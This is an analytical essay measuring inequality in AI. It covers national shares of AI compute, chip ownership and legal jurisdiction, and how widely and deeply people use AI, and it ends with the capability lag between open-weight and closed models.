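The American share appears to be rising. The United States received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. If about a third of all the compute in the customs data arrived in those six months, which seems plausible because sales were growing fast, the American share before 2026 would have been about 69%.

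The same article reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Since China has 10% of the compute, its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. The article attributes this to China's reliance on less powerful chip models and to export controls.

Customs data can also be wrong, because smugglers misreport their shipments. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An analyst who used only Malaysia's records would count those chips as still being in Malaysia.

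Europe has very little on any of these measures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5% in 2025. They also note that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic. They found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

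Per-person comparisons show larger gaps. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* says that the United States has 200 times as many servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. But these are secure internet servers, which run ordinary websites and online services, so they are only an indirect measure of AI. The World Bank used several such measures because data on chip ownership by country are scarce, and it calls its findings "just indicative".

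Using general computing infrastructure as a substitute for AI compute understates the United States' share. The country has 72–75% of AI compute, but only about 50% of the capacity on the Top500 list of supercomputers and nearly 40% of the capacity in co-location data centres (buildings where companies rent space for their own machines).

### Counting countries and counting people

With 75% of compute in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere, the HHI for countries is:

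75² + 15² = 5,850

The remaining 10% would add at most 100 points, if one country had all of it, so the effective number is about 1.7 countries. The customs figures of 72%, 10% and 18% give an HHI between about 5,280 and 5,450, assuming no other country has more than China, and an effective number between 1.8 and 1.9.

To compare people instead, we also need populations.

| | Share of compute | Share of people | Compute per person (world average = 1) |
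|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world | 10% | 79% | 0.13 |
| China | 15% | 17% | 0.88 |
| United States | 75% | 4% | 18.75 |

China is the second-largest holder of AI compute by a wide margin, yet its compute per person is slightly below the world average. The United States has about 21 times as much compute per person as China and almost 150 times as much as the rest of the world.

To draw the Lorenz curve, we start with the people who have the least compute. The bottom 79% of people have 10% of the compute, and the bottom 96% have 25%. The area under the curve is 0.094, so the Gini is 1 − 2 × 0.094, or about 0.81. With the customs figures, the Gini is 0.73, mainly because the rest of the world has 18% of the compute instead of 10%. The two values come from different sets of estimates, so the lower one doesn't show that compute became more equal.

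Both results are lower bounds because they assume that everyone in a group has the same amount. Any inequality within a group would lower the Lorenz curve and raise the Gini. For example, "rest of the world" includes the European Union, which has about 5% of the world's people and at most 5% of its compute. Making the EU a separate group with the full 5% of compute raises the Gini from 0.81 to 0.85. Splitting up the remaining countries, many of which have almost no AI chips, would raise it further.

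The assumption is even less realistic inside the United States, where it means every American holds an equal share of Google's and Microsoft's data centres. Under this assumption, the Gini is 0.81 and the effective number of holders is about 580 million people, far more than actually control the world's AI compute. If we counted as holders only the people who can decide what the chips do, the Gini would be almost 1.

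Comparing countries also requires choosing how much each one counts. Branko Milanovic's *Worlds Apart* (2005), a book about world incomes, distinguishes three concepts of inequality. The first compares countries' average incomes and counts each country once, so Luxembourg counts as much as India. The second also uses national averages but weights each country by its population. The third compares individuals by their own incomes.

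The Gini of 0.81 uses the second concept. To use the first, suppose there are 195 countries and that all of them except the United States and China have the same compute per person. The Gini is then only 0.44. Counted this way, the United States is one outlier among 195 countries, most of which are equally badly off. When we weight by population, what matters is that 4% of people live in a country with three-quarters of the compute. (The 0.44 isn't a lower bound, because it would fall if many small countries had more per person than the large ones.)

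The unweighted and population-weighted Ginis can move in opposite directions. If China doubled its compute and no other country changed its own, the Gini that counts each country once would rise from 0.44 to 0.45, because a second country would have pulled away from the other 193. The Gini weighted by population would fall from 0.81 to 0.80, because 1.4 billion people would have moved closer to the American level. Milanovic found the same split for incomes in the last decades of the twentieth century, when China's growth reduced population-weighted inequality between countries while unweighted inequality rose.

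Milanovic's third concept would be the most informative, but it hardly works for chips. Household surveys can measure what people earn, whereas almost everyone would report having no AI chips. A survey of how much AI people use would be more useful.

### Where a chip is, who owns it and whose law applies

Country totals usually assign a chip to the country where it is located, but the government there may have little say over it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compares the positions held by companies headquartered in a country with the activities on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine recorded positions, while production and operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory, including the assembly and testing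 of chips. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection alone establishes government control.

Two principles of international law explain much of the confusion. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. So a data centre in France run by an American company is subject to French law, but the United States can also regulate it through the company. The United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever the data are stored.

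Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, recorded who operated 775 existing and planned data-centre projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value. For projects said to involve AI, the figures were 27% and 56%. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the total value.

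The 48% is quite uncertain. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. They used money as a stand-in for computing capacity, and their data end in 2024. Their search may also have favoured large American companies, because it began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects" and gave partnerships with large companies as an example.

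Even so, the result allows a rough estimate of how much compute American law can reach. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute on its territory, and another 18% is in neither the United States nor China. If American companies operate 48% of that 18%, they add about 9 percentage points, for a total of around 81%.

It is easier for a government to have legal jurisdiction over a data centre than to control it. Richardson and colleagues point out that when several governments claim jurisdiction, the outcome depends on their power to enforce their claims, whether the company cooperates and any agreements between the governments. The host government can send inspectors or cut off the electricity, and the company's home government can threaten its executives and the rest of its business.

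A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, shows that a site's location, ownership and governing law can involve different countries. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus, and several American companies will help operate it. Emirati law applies because of the location, but American law applies to the American operators, and American export controls cover the advanced American chips the campus needs. Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus.

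A ranking by location would count all of this compute as the Emirates'. A ranking by the user's nationality would count Stargate UAE as American, and a list of governments that could stop the project would include both countries. The choice of measure could matter a lot, because Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the full campus will have 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

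Chinese companies' use of foreign clouds creates a different mismatch. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds, and that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use chips this way. If ByteDance rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, customs records count them under Malaysia and a list of owners counts them under the United States, although a Chinese company is using them. The 10% for China therefore understates how much compute Chinese companies can use, but the United States could cut off the rented part by changing its rules.

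Researchers at Oxford and Aalto give the highest level of sovereignty only to countries whose data centres are on their own territory and run by domestic companies. In their census, only the United States, China and a few European countries meet that test, according to ITPro.

Poor countries could in principle rent chips abroad too, which would make their lack of data centres less important. So far they have rented very little. The World Bank estimates that high-income countries bought 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries about 0%. Those who do rent may get worse terms. The Decoder describes start-ups in Kenya whose staff work at night because overseas computing capacity is cheaper then. Measuring the compute each country uses, rather than the compute located there, would make China look better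 off but would barely change the results for the poorest countries.

### Shares and votes

Ownership of AI chips can be traced through companies to their individual shareholders. By this measure, millions of people each own a tiny piece of the world's AI compute, many of them without knowing it, through a pension fund. This is a reasonable way to measure who profits from the chips but a poor way to measure who controls them, because fund managers usually cast the votes for shares held in their funds, and some shares carry more votes than others.

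At Meta, for example, founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg held about 13% of the shares but about 61% of the votes in early 2025, according to the proxy statement the company sent to shareholders that year. He had so many votes because he held nearly all of the roughly 340 million Class B shares, which had ten votes each, compared with one vote for each of the roughly 2.2 billion Class A shares.

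The general rule is simple. Suppose one person holds a fraction b of all the shares, each with m votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote:

Share of votes = mb / (mb + 1 − b)

The holder has a majority whenever b is more than 1/(m + 1). With ten votes a share, about 9.1% of the company is enough.

Meta owned about 2.25 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 11% of the world total. If we divide them among shareholders in proportion to their shares, Zuckerberg's part is about 300,000, assuming his stake hadn't changed much. But he has a majority of the votes, so he can elect the whole board, which oversees all 2.25 million. The other shareholders own most of Meta and are entitled to most of any dividends, but together they can't outvote him.

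## How many people use AI, and how evenly is the use spread?

Roughly a billion people of working age used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft puts the share at 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64, up from 17.8% in the first quarter, according to a September report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). Use is spread far more widely than chips are. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute but only about 7% of these users. The American rate was 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), but Americans make up only about 4% of the world's working-age population.

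### Reach in rich and poor countries

Reach is the share of a population that uses AI at all in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, however little. The table combines its figures with second-quarter figures from อินโฟเควสท์. The Global North means the richer industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea, and the Global South means most of Africa and Latin America, and parts of Asia.

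| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Between late 2025 and early 2026, AI's reach rose by 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, with adoption growing more than twice as fast in the North. That is accurate in percentage points, but the North started from a higher level. In relative terms, reach grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, and over the whole period in the table it grew by 26% and 24%. The ratio between the two regions has therefore hardly changed, and "more than twice as fast"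 makes the South sound as if it is falling behind much more quickly than it is.

Most AI users live in the Global South. The world figures imply that the North has about 20% of the working-age population. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of that group used AI, which accounts for about 5.5 percentage points of the 17.8% worldwide rate, or 31% of all users. The other 69% were in the South.

Internet access explains much of the gap. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. If we divide each region's reach by these figures, about 31% of people online in the North use AI, compared with about 23% in the South, so the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

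Individual countries differ much more than the two regions. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, while Thailand has 13.4%. (IT之家 reports 70.1% for the Emirates, which was the first-quarter figure.) The United States ranks 21st, even though it has most of the world's chips on its territory.

AI use in South Korea rose from 25.9% in mid-2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft thinks better performance in Asian languages drove much of the growth in the region. In Japanese, for example, GPT-4o scored 69% on a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, six points below its score in English. A year later GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese, slightly above its English score. The timing is consistent with Microsoft's explanation, but new government policies were also taking effect in Japan, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

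### From Windows computers to people

Microsoft can't observe everyone who uses AI, so it starts with Windows computers and extrapolates. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), describe the method, which covers 147 economies. It multiplies three numbers:

AI user share = share of Windows users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

The first number comes from telemetry, the diagnostic data that Windows computers send to Microsoft if their users allow it. These data show visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The calculation leaves out people who use their computer for less than 90 minutes a month, because they may do most things on another device, and counting them would make AI use look too low.

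In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users refuse to share these data. If fewer people than average agree, Misra and colleagues mix the country's result with the world average:

Adjusted share = (a/A) × country's share + (1 − a/A) × world average

Here a is the proportion of the country's users who agree to share data, and A is the proportion worldwide. Suppose that 50% of a country's observed Windows users use AI, compared with 30% worldwide, and that people there are half as likely as average to share data. The adjusted share is then 40%. The adjustment prevents a small, unusual sample from producing an extreme result, but it also makes a country with really high use look closer to the worldwide average.

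The second number is based on the count of PCs and tablets per working-age person, which Misra and colleagues rescale so that the country with the fewest devices scores 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1. They add the minimum because estimates for the poorest countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. That concern is reasonable, but the exact value matters a lot. If the country with the fewest devices had two for every 100 people, the formula would treat it as if it had ten. A minimum of 0.05 would roughly halve its estimated number of AI users.

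The estimate is weakest for phones, because Microsoft infers AI use on them from general web traffic. If 10% of a country's people use AI on a computer, and mobile devices generate 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, the method assumes that 15% use AI on a phone. To avoid counting people twice, it also assumes that using AI on one device doesn't make someone more likely to use it on the other. The overlap is then 10% × 15% = 1.5%, and the total is 10% + 15% − 1.5% = 23.5%.

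But people who use ChatGPT on a computer are surely more likely than others to have it on their phone. If all the computer users in this example also used AI on a phone, the true total would be 15%, and the estimate would be more than 50% too high. Misra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect a slight overestimate, but it could be larger in countries where people mostly use phones.

In 15 economies with especially low internet access, an estimated 23% of people online used AI in 2025 on average, compared with 20% in the other economies. In Zambia the figure was 34%, although only 12% of the whole working-age population used AI. This suggests that many people start using AI as soon as they can get online. But the minimum score for computers and the adjustment for phones both have the largest effect in countries like Zambia, so part of the high estimates there may come from the method.

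Data are also limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China, which has about a sixth of the world's people. Some countries with too little data share a regional estimate. Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, for instance, are among eight East African countries given the same figure.

Trends within a country are probably more reliable than levels, because many of these errors stay about the same from one quarter to the next. An exception would be a country where people are moving their AI use from computers to phones faster than their other browsing. Web-traffic data from the company Similarweb could provide an independent check. The OECD analysis *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses these data to compare countries and demographic groups.

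### Accounts, weekly users and people

OpenAI's user count is higher than Microsoft's estimate for all AI products combined. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, while Microsoft's estimate of 18.8% of about 5.4 billion working-age people comes to about 1.0 billion. A weekly count should, if anything, be lower, because it leaves out people who use AI less than once a week.

The few months between the figures explain little of the difference, because reach has been rising by about one percentage point a quarter, which would add only about 50 million people by September. The remaining 130 million or so could be teenagers under 15 and people over 64, whom Microsoft leaves out. A company may also count people twice if they have separate accounts for work and home, and Microsoft may have missed many users, especially those who have only a phone. Without more detail from OpenAI,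 we can't tell how much each of these contributes.

Accounts can also undercount people. A family might share one subscription, and a teacher might use one account with a whole class.

The number of users also depends on the length of the period. If 100 people in a town use AI every day and another 100 use it once every four weeks, the town has 200 monthly users but only about 125 users in a typical week. Comparing one company's weekly users with another's monthly users would therefore overstate the second company's relative popularity.

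Adding up the users of different companies' products counts some people more than once, because many people use more than one product. If 80 of the town's residents use one chatbot and 50 use another, between 80 and 130 residents use at least one of the two.

Cumulative counts are larger because they include people who tried a chatbot once and never returned. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, published in late 2025, said that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools, which happens to match OpenAI's later figure for weekly use.

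### Anthropic's usage index

Anthropic measures how much each country or American state uses its model Claude relative to its population:

Usage index = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

An index of 1 means a place uses Claude as much as its working-age population would suggest. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Singapore had an index of 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia had 0.36 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria. The United States had the largest share of total use, at 21.6%, and India had the second largest, but India's index was only 0.27 because it has so many people.

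These differences closely follow income. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person typically had a 0.7% higher index. At that rate, a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person (2 to the power of 0.7). By this estimate, Claude use is somewhat more even across countries than income is. This is a correlation, and making a country richer wouldn't necessarily raise its use by the same amount, because rich countries also tend to have better internet connections and more office work.

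The index covers the customers of one company, which doesn't offer Claude in China. Its rankings can also differ greatly from those based on Microsoft's estimates. South Korea was fifth on the index in 2025 but 25th in Microsoft's ranking of reach that summer. One possible reason is that Koreans who used AI were unusually likely to choose Claude. Another is that the index counts conversations, so a fairly small number of heavy users can give a country a high score.

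In the United States, Washington, DC, had the highest index, at 3.82, followed by Utah at 3.78. Income explains less of the variation between states than between countries, and occupations explain more. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the differences between states.

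Use became more even across the states in late 2025. Appel and colleagues report that the Gini coefficient of the index fell from 0.37 in August to 0.32 in November. At that pace it would reach zero in about a year and a half, which they round to two years.

Much of a fall like this can come from chance. Each state's index is based on a sample of conversations, so a state with an unusually high reading in August would probably have had a lower one in November even if nobody there had changed their habits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each state's August use from its mix of jobs, which doesn't depend on the sample. On that basis, closing 90% of the gap would take four to five years. When they gave more weight to states with larger populations, the result was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that states weren't converging. Three months of data can't settle whether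 they are, though a later report found that the gap had narrowed slightly further.

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten highest-use American states' share of use had fallen from 40% to 38%, while the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use had risen from 45% to 48%. Use therefore became more even across American states but not across countries.

The 48% is the top 20 countries' share of "per-capita usage", which appears to mean the sum of every country's use per person, with each country counted once. It doesn't mean that those countries had 48% of all conversations.

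The Gini of 0.32 also counts each state once, so Wyoming has as much weight as California. Counting people instead of states can produce a much lower figure. The five states with the most use accounted for nearly half of all use in November and had 38% of the working-age population. If everyone within those five states used Claude equally, and everyone within the remaining states did too, the Gini would be about 0.12. The true figure is higher because people within each group differ, but most of that inequality is between individuals, which a comparison of states can't show.

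### Heavy and typical users

In the United States, depth of use (how much AI work a person draws on) has recently grown much faster than reach. The share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, which uses polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos. Microsoft's estimate of American reach rose only from 31.3% to 33.0% between the first and second quarters. The two sources cover slightly different months and ages, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in growth. Many occasional users must have started using AI almost every day.

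Programmers have increased their use even more sharply by handing work to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Microsoft counted 83,000 agent-related pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. That is a 28-fold rise in ten months, while AI's reach worldwide grew by perhaps a fifth.

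Averages like these hide large differences between users. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that a user at the 95th percentile of one of its paid plans used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Reasoning tokens are those a model generates while working through a problem, before it answers. The comparison covers only users of one paid plan, so it leaves out the differences between paying and free users.

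A ratio between two percentiles doesn't tell us how the total is divided, but we can get a rough idea by assuming a shape for the distribution. Suppose use is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, as incomes roughly do. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so:

σ = ln 7 / 1.645 = 1.18

Gini = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1 = 0.60

σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of use, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If use is lognormal, the heaviest 5% of subscribers use about 32% of reasoning tokens, and the lightest half use about 12%. Real use may well be more unequal, because a few subscribers who run agents all day could be much further above the 95th percentile than a lognormal curve implies.

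OpenAI has also reported a widening gap between firms that use AI heavily and typical firms. The January figure compares individual subscribers, so the two findings don't form a trend. A firm can become a heavier user by giving AI to more of its staff, even if nobody who already had it uses it more.

The gap between firms can also widen because new customers join. Say five firms use 10, 10, 20, 40 and 70 units of AI per worker. The heaviest user uses 3.5 times as much as the median firm. If four newcomers join with 10 units each, the median falls from 20 to 10 and the ratio doubles to 7, although none of the original firms has changed its use. To find out whether heavy users are increasing their use faster than other firms, OpenAI would need to follow the same firms over time.

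### Why tokens are not value

Someone who uses seven times as many tokens doesn't necessarily get seven times the benefit. A short answer might persuade a patient to see a doctor in time, while an agent could use millions of tokens failing to fix a minor bug. Reasoning models also use more tokens on harder problems, which they are more likely to get wrong. As models become more efficient, the same work can take fewer tokens, so a fall in token use needn't mean anyone is worse off.

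Anthropic's data give a rough idea of how loosely use and benefit are related. Appel and colleagues had Claude estimate, for a million conversations from November 2025, how long each task took with AI, how long it would have taken without AI, and whether the task succeeded.

| Type of request | Time without AI | Time with AI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and fixing software | 3.3 hours | 15.8 minutes | 61% |
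| Managing everyday life | 1.8 hours | 14.7 minutes | 78% |

Both kinds of task took people about 15 minutes with Claude, but software tasks saved almost twice as much time. Software requests also failed more often, and if we assume that failed tasks save nothing, software's advantage shrinks from about 95% to about 50%. These are Claude's own estimates, and an hour saved isn't worth the same to everyone. Still, they show that two people who spend equal time with AI can get quite different amounts out of it.

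Tokens are better evidence of value when customers pay for each one, because subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee don't save money by using fewer. Anthropic found that businesses using its API tended to use Claude more for the kinds of task that cost more, which suggests they thought those tasks were worth the money. But spending is still a biased measure of benefit, because a rich firm can spend more on a trivial task than a student can on an important one.

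### Free plans, paid plans and agents

A free user and a paying user each count as one person in a measure of reach, but they may get very different help. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp et al., 2025) divides unequal access to AI agents into availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents someone can run).

Free and paid plans can be equally available but differ in quantity and quality. For example, a free plan might allow ten tasks a day with an agent that succeeds half the time, while a paid plan allows 100 tasks a day with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. A free user could then complete five tasks a day and a paying user 80, a 16-fold difference. Quantity accounts for a factor of 10 and quality for a factor of 1.6.

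That calculation treats tasks as interchangeable, which often understates how much quality matters. If a job requires more skill than the free agent has, running that agent ten times may not help. But when answers are easy to check, someone with many weak agents can keep trying until one succeeds. Even paying users can't use models that developers haven't released.

Quality also matters when agents deal with each other. If a tenant's agent negotiates the rent with a landlord's agent, the tenant's result depends on which agent is better, so upgrading both could leave the tenant no better off. Sharp and colleagues think this makes agents different from earlier digital tools, because people can delegate their goals to agents that compete directly. By contrast, a student who uses a free chatbot to understand algebra loses little if another student has a better one, unless they are competing in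 an exam.

A subscription also takes a much larger share of income in poor countries. At $20 a month, it takes 0.5% of a monthly income of $4,000 and 10% of a monthly income of $200. Even if a company offers the same price everywhere, people in poor countries are therefore less able to afford it.

### Is AI use broad?

A billion users sounds broad, but the Gini coefficient for AI use is at least 0.8. For the first quarter of 2026, suppose that 17.8% of working-age people used AI, that they all used it equally, and that everyone else used none. The rule for people who hold nothing then gives:

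Gini = 1 − 0.178 × (1 − 0) = 0.82

If the 18.8% of working-age people who used AI in the second quarter all used it equally, the Gini coefficient across all working-age people would be 0.81. Any differences among users would raise it. If use among them were as unequal as in the lognormal example, with a Gini of 0.60, and 17.8% of working-age people used AI, the Gini across all working-age people would be 1 − 0.178 × 0.4, or about 0.93.

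When all users are treated as equal, the Gini is just the share of people who don't use AI, so the 0.82 adds no evidence against calling AI use broad beyond the 17.8%. Calculated the same way, the Gini would be about 0.67 in the United States and 0.27 in the United Arab Emirates. The 0.82 also can't be compared with the Gini of 0.81 for compute in the previous section, which assumed that everyone within a country, or group of countries, had an equal share. Under that assumption, the Gini for AI use across the Global North and South is only about 0.11, because the shares of people using AI in the two regions are fairly close. Nearly all of the 0.82 comes from differences between people within each region.

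Reach doesn't distinguish people who choose not to use AI from people who can't. Assuming all AI users are online, about 86% of non-users in the North and about 59% in the South have internet access. Many of them could use a free chatbot, but some don't want to, and others may not know what it could do for them or may lack the skills to use it. The remaining 41% of non-users in the South are offline, so they don't have that choice. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

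Another measure is the number of people who could get at least a guaranteed minimum of AI use. For example, a government might count everyone who could complete ten everyday tasks a day with a good model, in their own language, for no more than 1% of their income. This fits the meaning of access better than reach does, because it concerns what people can do. It also partly accounts for quality and quantity.

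Two towns can have almost the same Gini coefficient for AI use but very different reach, the share of residents who use AI at all. Suppose each town has ten residents who together complete 100 tasks a day with AI. In the first, nine people do one task each and the tenth does 91. In the second, two people do 50 each and the other eight do none. The Gini coefficient is 0.81 in the first town and 0.80 in the second, but reach is 100% in the first and 20% in the second.

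A minimum can favour either town, depending on where we set it. If it is one task a day, everyone in the first town reaches it, compared with two people in the second. If it is ten tasks, only one person in the first town reaches it, fewer than in the second. These figures count the tasks people do, but measuring access would mean counting the tasks each person could do. The right level depends on what people need AI for, and it would have to rise as schools, employers and public offices came to expect more use of it.

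A guaranteed minimum seems the best of the three tests for judging whether access is broad, though it is hard to set. Reach is much easier to measure and is still useful as a lower bound, since anyone who uses AI must have some access to it. Depth is more useful for spotting who might be gaining an advantage over others. A guaranteed minimum can't prevent such advantages. Even if free plans became good enough for everyone's everyday tasks, the tenant in the earlier example could still lose to a landlord who could afford a better agent.

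## How far behind the strongest systems are the ones open to the public?

By early December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best one that anyone could pay to use. Anthropic and OpenAI also had stronger models that they hadn't released, and outsiders can't tell exactly how far ahead those were.

We measure capability with lags like these because it can't be divided into shares. Chips and tokens add up to a world total that we can divide among their holders. But when Google trains a better model, Anthropic's models don't get worse, and one person's use of a model doesn't take it away from anyone else, though users do compete for the chips that run it. Test scores don't add up to a total either, since two models that each solve half the problems in an exam might solve the same half.

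Calculating shares from capability scores gives meaningless answers because most capability scales have an arbitrary zero. If two models score 130 and 174, the stronger one has 57% of the points. If we subtract 100 from both scores, its share rises to 71%, although neither model has changed and the gap between them is still 44 points.

We can therefore measure gaps in score, the time one model takes to match another, and the cost of reaching a given score. We can also count the developers near the top, though the count depends on the cut-off we choose. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the October scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot had 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each had 53. Counting Anthropic itself, one developer was within two points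 of the top score, two were within three, and four were within five.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single test, or benchmark, is a poor way to track AI progress over several years. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores are too close to distinguish them, and older models may score close to zero on a harder replacement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

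The method adapts item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the known results:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 14 points above that should score 80%, and one 14 points below should score 20%. With a steeper slope, scores go from very low to very high over a smaller range of capability.

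A model tested on two benchmarks links them, so models with no benchmark in common can still be compared. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has been tested on the other's benchmark. A third model scores 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model is 14 points above the old model and 14 points below the new one, so the new model is 28 points ahead of the old one.

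Epoch AI corrects the scores for guessing before it fits the formula. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. The formula does not determine where the scale's zero lies or how large a point is. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixed both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150.

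Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in early November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represented about four months of progress:

5 / 14 × 12 months = 4.3 months

GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 by 17 November, about a week after Fable 5.2 came out, so OpenAI didn't need four months to catch up. Four months is how long the industry usually takes to improve by five points, but a particular developer may already have its next model nearly ready.

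The order of models is probably more reliable than the distances between them. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure AI prices. Ten benchmarks linked older models to newer ones. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that newer models had seen the questions during training, and six showed possible signs. Removing those six left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but roughly halved the estimated effect of rising capability on quality-adjusted prices under two of the three ways Zhu handled measurement error. The ECI is a different scale, but it also depends on linking benchmarks, so the size of a five-point gap on it is less certain than which model is ahead.

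### The best models anyone can download

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag directly, without converting a gap in points into time. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to match or beat its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

| Model | Score on 3 December 2026 | Closed model that got there first | Lag |
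|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open model) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open model) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. If the next one arrived 100 days after Kimi, the average lag over that period would be 114 days. Lags measured on release day therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

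The lag also depends on whether we measure access or control. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of Fable 5.1's standard, through its API on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. It released the weights 12 days later, so people had to wait 64 days for a copy they could keep.

A gap in score can widen suddenly, but a lag grows by only one day per day. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Artificial Analysis calculated that Kimi's weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only days after the weights came out, which immediately widened the gap in score but did not make the lag grow any faster.

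Gaps measured in points and in months can also be inconsistent for a whole group of models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that leading open models were three months, or about seven ECI points, behind. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points. But at 14 points a year, seven points would equal six months and eight points almost seven months.

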